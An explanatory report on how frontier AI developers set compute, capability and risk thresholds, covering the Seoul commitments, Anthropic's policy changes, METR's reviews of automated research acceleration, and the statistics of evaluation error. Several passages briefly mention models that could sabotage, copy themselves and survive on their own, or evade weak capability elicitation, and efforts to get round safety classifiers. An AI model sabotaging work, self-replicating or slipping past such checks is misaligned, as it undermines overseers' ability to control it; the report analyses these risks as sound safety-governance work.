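# Simple thresholds and probabilistic risk assessment in frontier AI safety evaluation

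## What is decided, and the three kinds of threshold

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model or system at or near the most capable in existence. Its developer has to decide repeatedly whether it is safe enough to train further, to use inside the company or to release. One broad way to decide is to use a simple criterion that decision-makers can apply directly, such as a level of skill in biology or hacking beyond which the company must add protections. The other is probabilistic risk assessment, which has long been familiar in nuclear engineering. Analysts break each path to harm into steps, give every step a probability and combine them into an estimate of the risk. A simple criterion is quick to apply but may measure the wrong thing, while a detailed model addresses the harm itself but may depend on inputs that are little better than guesses. How far to rely on each is an open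 question in AI safety, and much of the argument comes from older fields such as aviation, finance and statistics.

### The decision

A developer with a newly trained model can release it, restrict it to certain users or uses, hold it until staff have added safeguards, or stop. The developer faces this choice more than once. At OpenAI, a model moves from research, where it runs in sealed-off test environments, to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and then to outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move. A Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The company says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

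The operator is whoever must apply a criterion when the decision is due. Here that is a company employee, but it could also be an auditor or a regulator. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation based on risk assessment, outside testing and limits on pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

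An assessment that took half a year could easily outlast a developer's lead. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Amodei wrote in an essay that leading US developers are often only a few months apart, and that he called a six-week postponement of training substantial. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also described the delays as costly, less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut.

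On the day of the decision, the operator has test results for the model and its safeguards, but little information about the people who might misuse it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies know what their systems can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. A company that goes ahead without that intelligence still accepts some level of risk, even if nobody has written down a figure.

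### One example: a novice and a pathogen

A model that has learned a lot of virology may be able to help a novice make a pathogen. That ability is the hazard, or source of possible harm, and it exists as soon as training ends, even if nobody ever uses the model. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. It also depends on how many people want to make a pathogen, whether they can get access to the model, whether its refusals hold, and how well prepared hospitals and governments are.

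The same hazard can carry very different levels of risk, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a novice who attempts this succeeds once in 1,000 tries without the model and three times in 1,000 with it. The uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of success from using the model, is 0.2 percentage points. If ten people a year try, the model adds one success every fifty years on average. If a thousand try, it adds two a year. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so testing the model alone could not distinguish them.

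Nobody can measure the risk directly, so developers measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. They use capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do in order to inform a safety decision. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two kinds. A model evaluation examines the model's outputs, for instance by scoring its answers to a fixed set of biology questions. A contextual evaluation examines what people manage to do with the model. One example is an uplift study, in which some participants work on a task with the model and others without it, and researchers compare the results.

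Both remain proxies. Evaluators do not stage biological attacks, so they measure things like the accuracy of a protocol or the hours saved in planning, but someone with a good plan would still have to build the weapon. Participants' expertise can also affect the results. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study, now several model generations old, in which differences in expertise were more likely to affect the success of participants' attack plans than access to a language model was.

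### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must do something more. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds on training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model), on the model's capabilities, and on risk. Compute is a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Each quantity is closer than the last to what people care about, but harder to measure.

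A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and a US executive order in force in 2024 set reporting requirements at 10²⁶. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can forecast the figure while planning the training run, before there is a model to test. But compute is only weakly linked to harm. If one developer trains on virology papers and another removes them, the two models can have the same training compute but give a novice very different amounts of help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same criticism in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025): small models with harmful abilities fall below the threshold, while large harmless ones exceed it and overwhelm evaluators.

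Koessler and colleagues therefore use compute as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Experts disagree about even this limited use. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). On using compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny, private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. But respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

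Capability thresholds concern what a model can do. Most developers have settled on roughly the same threshold for biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, summarises it as the point where a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. A model that only repeats what a library offers therefore provides no uplift. Developers can test a model against the threshold only late in training or afterwards. Capabilities are much more closely related to harm than the number of operations used in training, but measuring them leaves out the number of would-be attackers and the state of society's defences. Koessler and colleagues add that companies setting these thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without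 asking how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

In their scheme, an activity may go ahead below a capability threshold, but above it only with adequate safety measures. Usage of the term varies. Schuett and colleagues include safeguards in their definition of a capability threshold, and reserve "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

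A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation rules, under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Risk thresholds address harm directly, but they are the last of the three kinds that an operator can check, because estimating risk requires the capability results, the terms of release, the strength of the safeguards and some view of who will attack. Because there have been so few incidents, most of those inputs come from modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in principle but too unreliable, for now, to determine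 a decision alone.

The wording of a limit also needs care. A limit that covers fewer scenarios has to be stricter, because those scenarios make up only part of the total risk. American rocket-launch rules once allowed 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same sum. The period matters too, since a limit on harm within twelve months would leave out a pathogen that takes the novice three years to make. Koessler and colleagues want the limit to apply to the absolute increase in risk that the AI system causes over a baseline. In the invented figures above, the model triples the novice's chance of success, which sounds alarming but may mean one extra success in fifty years. It is also unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market.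 If it includes systems that competitors are about to release, each company can use its competitors' recklessness to excuse its own.

### The Seoul commitments

Setting thresholds became an international pledge in May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. Signatories undertake to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to say what process they will follow if a model reaches one (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed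 to develop shared risk thresholds.

The text lets a company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors. Most companies chose capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve such documents and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

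### Four tests of an actionable measure

The Seoul text ends with the remark that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. That is a good requirement, and it needs spelling out. A measure is simple and actionable if it passes four tests:

- the operator can observe it before the decision;
- it has a stated cut-off;
- the operator can apply it without help from the person who designed it;
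- it comes with the action that follows.

The measure must be observable before the release decision, which rules out some otherwise good candidates. For example, a count of attacks in which the model played a part would track harm very well, but it would only be available after the model was released.

A cut-off does not have to be a number. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 32% of experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative, the highest neutral share for any statement. But a cut-off must make clear which results cross it, and the common biological threshold does not quite do this, because two careful people can look at the same uplift study and disagree about whether the model "significantly" enabled the novices. The threshold becomes a cut-off once the developer specifies which result on which test counts as significant.

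An auditor or a regulator can use a measure only if it is independent of its designer. The statement that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors drew the strongest agreement of the 98 statements in the survey, with a mean of 1.56. A criterion that only its author can interpret also lets the author reinterpret it when the result is inconvenient.

A threshold is only an observation unless it specifies what action should follow. In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the action is to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability. The experts in the survey mostly wanted companies to disclose a breach and inform key stakeholders, but did not agree on what else should happen.

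The EU's compute threshold passes all four tests. A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance, the cut-off is a number, anyone with the training records can check the compute figure, and the Act lists the duties that follow, including model evaluations and incident reporting. It is also the worst guide to harm of any threshold discussed so far. Passing the tests shows only that people can use a measure, not that it measures the right thing.

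### Simple or complex, capability or risk

A complex probabilistic assessment is an explicit model that outputs a distribution of harm. For the pathogen example, it would include the number of attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the deaths that might follow, each with a range of uncertainty. "Explicit" means that a critic can change one input and see how the output changes. The distribution matters because very different risks can have the same average. A certainty of ten deaths a year and a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a million deaths have the same expected toll, but few regulators would treat them alike. Many regulators set several limits, each specifying the maximum frequency they will accept for a given number of fatalities.

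The distinction between capability and risk thresholds is separate from the distinction between simple and complex approaches. The aviation limit is a risk threshold that fits in one line, but showing that a given aircraft meets it takes a lot of work. Risk criteria can be even cruder. Koessler and colleagues mention the qualitative rule "only proceed if risk is deemed low", which is easy to remember but has no usable cut-off.

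Determining whether a model has reached a capability threshold can be slow and laborious. Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has a Critical level of cyber capability if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out attacks that use them, without a human directing it from one stage to the next. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet that definition. On September 1, after more evidence and further evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did. That took weeks, even though evaluators can test this ability on computers. Uplift studies in a laboratory can take months because the novices need time to do the work.

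A developer can also combine the approaches. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. This way, the detailed modelling happens in advance and the operator has a short rule to apply when making a decision. An OECD blog post with the same title as their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes a workshop where several participants said that translating a level of risk into a level of capability was difficult, and that uncertainty about how to do it had led developers to set their thresholds in quite different ways.

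## How a capability threshold works as a rule for decisions

Developers that use capability thresholds write down in advance which model abilities would worry them and which protections each would call for. Three of the largest developers publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

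### From a threat to a safeguard

The developer starts from a threat scenario, a short account of who might do what harm with the model's help. In biology, the scenario usually involves a novice who wants to make a pathogen. The developer then describes the ability that would make the scenario plausible. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses a separate threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

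Evaluators cannot directly observe whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so they choose tests as proxies for the dangerous ability and set a score that triggers an alert. Google DeepMind calls this score an alert threshold and aims to set it low enough that a model will reach it before acquiring the ability, which leaves time to prepare. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025, the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might do so within months. OpenAI also works in two stages. It first runs automated tests with "indicative" scores. A model that does well on them then undergoes slower assessment, such as probing by experts or an uplift study, in which staff try to find out whether the high score reflects a real ability or an error in the test.

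Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified the tests in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below the threshold. It said predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change also shifts the burden of proof, because staff must now treat a model as dangerous unless they can make that case, rather than as safe until it scores too high on a test. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, rather than rely on that judgement alone.

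At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. In both cases, the people who apply the threshold work for the company that wants to release the model.

The last step is to apply safeguards. For the novice weapons threshold, Anthropic maintains a package called ASL-3, which includes classifiers (smaller AI models that block dangerous exchanges), vetted access for researchers who need an exemption, rewards for outsiders who find a way round the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI asks for safeguards before release when a model reaches its "High" level. At "Critical", it also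 asks for them during development, because such a model could do serious harm even if it were never released.

### Three criteria and the four tests

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations passed all four tests of an actionable measure, but crossing it only creates a presumption under the Act that a model poses systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, while the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Training compute has become a poorer guide to which models need scrutiny since developers began putting more computation into the later stages of training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. A rule based only on compute would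 have given the older model closer scrutiny.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Examining the model alone cannot establish this, because "counterfactual" refers to what the same novice would have managed without the model. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so researchers can only compare a group that has the model with a group that doesn't, in an uplift study.

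OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could provide would therefore count as assistance under OpenAI's wording but be part of Anthropic's baseline. Such baselines also get harder to reconstruct every year, because participants in a control group have probably used AI systems for years and the organisers have to estimate what they would know otherwise.

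This criterion clearly passes one of the four tests because OpenAI has attached safeguards to it. The operator can observe question scores before release but rarely the counterfactual, OpenAI states no cut-off for "meaningful", and an outsider would have to ask the company how to interpret a borderline result. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it dealt with this uncertainty by applying the High safeguards while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

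The third criterion, Anthropic's for automated AI research, contains a number. One way for the company to cross the threshold is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is what it calls "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research;
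- the rate is also twice the fastest it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations;
- it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute;
- continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective scale by nine. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since it may not double progress. The company clarified this in April 2026 because some readers had taken the original wording to mean doubled productivity and others doubled progress. In July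 it amended the threshold again to exclude cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate is flat or slowing. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The following months showed how difficult this was. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR drew on the unredacted version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

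In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the document in which a developer sets out a model's test results and risks. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the estimate in the card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This lower bound does not rule out a factor of two. Anthropic nevertheless treated the model as below the threshold, and in early November it was still telling investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

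METR then published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR measured progress on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The cut-off is well inside that interval.

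The index does not show what caused the improvement either. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that the rate of progress has about doubled and that AI accounts for some 80% of the speed-up. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and the shares simply add, the rate without AI would have been 1.2. The new rate is double the old one but only about 1.7 times the rate without AI, and Anthropic's wording requires a doubling by both comparisons. On this reading, METR's best guesses fall short of the threshold, though a reader who looks only at the trend would say that Anthropic has reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold.

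On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with stated uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of research and the system card concerns a single model. But an operator who had only the number two and the test results could not have predicted either judgement.

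### The case for thresholds, beginning with speed

The argument for using thresholds despite these problems has four premises. A threshold gives an answer in time for the decision. A company that sets one in advance commits itself before it has a finished product it wants to release. Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Once it has, everyone knows what the company must do.

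Thresholds are supposed to differ from a detailed risk model most clearly in being faster to apply. Quick tests are fast, but finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold they stand for can take much longer. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its policy, it wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so it could not argue strongly either that the risk was low or that it was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

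Research acceleration takes even longer to detect, because the work behind a better benchmark score is finished before anyone records the score. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR's review of the models in use on July 15 came out sixteen weeks later, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more. Anthropic allows for the delay by counting a doubling it expects, as it did in November. This speeds up the decision but makes it depend on forecasts.

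A threshold therefore speeds up decisions mainly when the operator is willing to act on the alarm without waiting for the deeper assessment. Anthropic did this for biological risk in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The burden was tolerable because the classifiers and security measures did not stop the company from selling the model.

### Advance commitment and the pledge to pause

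*Responsible scaling policy v3*, by one of the people who worked with METR in 2023 to develop policies of this kind, describes the policies' first purpose as creating a forcing function. A company that has said it would be unsafe to train a model with a certain ability without certain protections must build those protections or stop, which gives its staff a reason to hurry. Deciding early also helps because people judge a danger more soberly before they have spent heavily on the model that poses it.

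Anthropic built its first policy, of September 2023, on this idea. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, described the second and third in detail, and left the fourth and above mostly for later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable, so a model would have to wait if its safeguards weren't ready.

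There is reasonable evidence that the commitment changed behaviour. Anthropic credits it with pushing staff to build better classifiers. That account is the company's own, but Anthropic did put the third level of safeguards into operation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Legislators in California and New York have since required developers to publish such frameworks.

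The detailed promises did not last as well. In October 2024, a year after the first version, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for capability elicitation, and that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged the effect on safety minimal. The new version extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, which the company said the science could not support. It also turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level's security must withstand. In each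 case, Anthropic relaxed a rule that it was itself bound by. It gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. For example, staff who must test every three months have little time to improve the tests.

Version 3, in February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations alone. It promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

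- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

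Neither covers the case that seems most likely, where a rival is close behind and has weak protections. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still pause in other circumstances, and said so more explicitly in April after readers asked.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said that the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that the US government had moved slowly, and that one company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described security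 against the most capable state attackers as not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the fourth and fifth levels so that they were easy to comply with, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic was right to be open about the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that people had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions, and that breaking them makes later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second post, thezvi calls the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since it asks for a "strong argument" and the company can change it at any time. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company will not keep.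 GovAI still worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The collective action argument has force. If two rivals are a few weeks behind, a pause by the leader may reduce the danger very little. But the competition already existed in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hardest. Anthropic kept its commitment while the safeguards were manageable and withdrew it before it had to meet the more demanding requirements of the higher levels. Only its reputation stood in the way, because the board can amend the policy after consulting the trust. So the premise about advance commitment is sound for protections that a company can build without too much sacrifice, but a commitment to halt needs somebody else to enforce it. Amodei seems to have reached a similar view about the industry. One of the principles he proposed for legislation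 in November would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless they have matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Non-binding commitments have had some success. Version 3 requires a public roadmap of non-binding goals, and the company grades itself on them. One goal was to be at least as good at getting around its own chemical and biological classifiers as all the participants in its reward programme combined, by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this as completed on October 6, after a comparison with reward programmes run between April and September. A published goal can evidently motivate people without a threat to halt anything, though Anthropic chose this goal itself and expected, with moderate confidence, to reach it.

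### Outside checks and the duty to act

Thresholds have helped outsiders more than their vague wording would suggest. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed a threshold because the threshold was published. The evaluators would have had much less to work with if the question had been whether the risk was acceptable.

But their access has depended on the company's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review, though it did neither. For the investigation into research acceleration, METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then removed most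 of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, which matter most to a threshold that a company can meet by expectation. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR where previously it had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement, though still far from the easy verification that a compute threshold allows.

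Whether crossing a threshold creates a clear duty to act depends on the framework. OpenAI's requires safeguards before the release of a model designated High. Anthropic's threshold for automated research leads to a longer and less definite list of measures. The company plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks on the models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews. It must obtain an outside review if the public version of a risk report omits so much that readers could not assess its conclusions. It must delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

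When Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, it told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". At the end of the month, Amodei announced in an essay that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve their successors, though he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the waiting period is in addition to the pause in general releases and the postponed training run, which the company will put off again if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. These are substantial steps, but the policy does not include the waiting period or the pause in releases among the measures it attaches to the threshold.

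## How well a capability evaluation can be characterised

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving came with an interval, so readers could see that it did not settle whether the company had reached a factor of two. Many capability results come with less information about their accuracy. An engineer who had to rely on a pressure gauge would ask about its properties first, and the same properties apply to a capability evaluation:

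- Random error is the scatter that comes from chance, such as which tasks the evaluators happened to choose and how the model happened to answer.
- Bias is a consistent error in one direction, which more testing of the same kind does not remove.
- Range is the span of ability over which the test can tell a weaker model from a stronger one.
- Repeatability is how closely the results agree when someone runs the test again, ideally a different team with its own software.
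- The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that pass. Sensitivity is the share that the test catches, so the two add up to 100%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless models that set off the alarm. Specificity is the share that pass.

Evaluators can estimate random error from a test's results, and they notice when a test is too easy to measure the best models' ability because those models solve almost all of it. They often know the direction of a bias but not its size. Repeatability is mostly unclear, since few outsiders can run a developer's tests on an unreleased model. Nobody knows the rates of misses and false alarms for catastrophic abilities, because measuring them would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless.

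Published safety tests give little help with this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass rate. About 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. The field had not agreed on what a good evaluation is when practitioners proposed some criteria in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025).

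### What a pass and an alarm are worth

The miss and false alarm rates are unknown, but invented figures show why they matter. Suppose that 10% of the models at a certain stage of development are dangerous, and that a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous. The test flags 90 of these and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 harmless models and passes the other 720.

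So 730 models pass, of which 10 are dangerous, or 1.4%. As a formula, the probability that a model is dangerous after a pass is

(prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × specificity) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.014,

where the prior is the probability of danger before the test. The alarm goes off for 270 models, of which 90 are dangerous, or 33%. Two alarms in three are therefore false, even though the test is fairly good, because there are so many more harmless models to begin with. An operator should still take the alarm seriously, since a one in three chance of a catastrophic ability is very high. It is a good reason to add safeguards that the company can afford and later remove, and a weaker reason to abandon the model.

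These figures assume that the evaluators brought out the best performance the model can give. Trying to do so is called capability elicitation, and it can involve giving the model tools, enough computation and software that lets it work through many steps. If weak elicitation cuts the sensitivity to 50%, the test misses 50 of the 100 dangerous models. Then 770 models pass and 6.5% of them are dangerous, more than four times the earlier figure. The test report would look just as reassuring, because a model that could have done a task with better tools gets the same score as one that could not do it at all.

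Developers know this is a weakness. Anthropic (2025) warned in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities. Outside evaluators may have little time to do better. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its capability tests and used five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

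The value of a pass also depends on the prior, which presumably rises as models improve. With a prior of 50% and the original test, 50 of the 450 models that pass are dangerous, or 11%. A developer that keeps the same test for several generations of models therefore gets less reassurance from each pass, even if the test's error rates stay the same.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. With the 10% prior and the original error rates, one dangerous model and 576 harmless ones would pass two independent tests, so about 0.2% of the models that pass both would be dangerous. But if the same team runs both tests with the same poor tools, the second will probably miss the same dangerous models as the first.

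### No failures in 300 trials

Some tests count how often a model does something unacceptable, such as giving weapons instructions to a person who asks for them. If a model refuses in all 300 attempts, its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 300 attempts, the limit is about 1%.

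If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails once in a hundred attempts would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. At that rate, a million such requests from users would produce about 10,000 harmful answers. Evaluators would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million, and three billion to lower it to one in a billion, which is the aviation limit per flight-hour.

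The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of one task often aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If 300 trials consist of 50 tasks with six runs each, and every run of a task comes out the same way, the evaluators have 50 independent results. The upper limit is then about 6% rather than 1%.

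Real attackers do not choose requests at random either. They keep rewording a request until it works, so a model can fail much more often against them than on the evaluators' prompts. Yu and colleagues recommend calling failure rates on such prompts observed frequencies rather than probabilities. They criticise AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, for reporting an 89% refusal rate with no confidence interval.

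### METR's time horizon

METR publishes an uncertainty interval with its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, so the errors are easier to see. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length. The model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

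To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. The interval around the estimate widens as the model fails fewer tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, almost a factor of five. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of thirteen. METR staff warned that the measurement was extremely noisy. On METR's earlier chart, horizons doubled about every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about fifteen months of progress.

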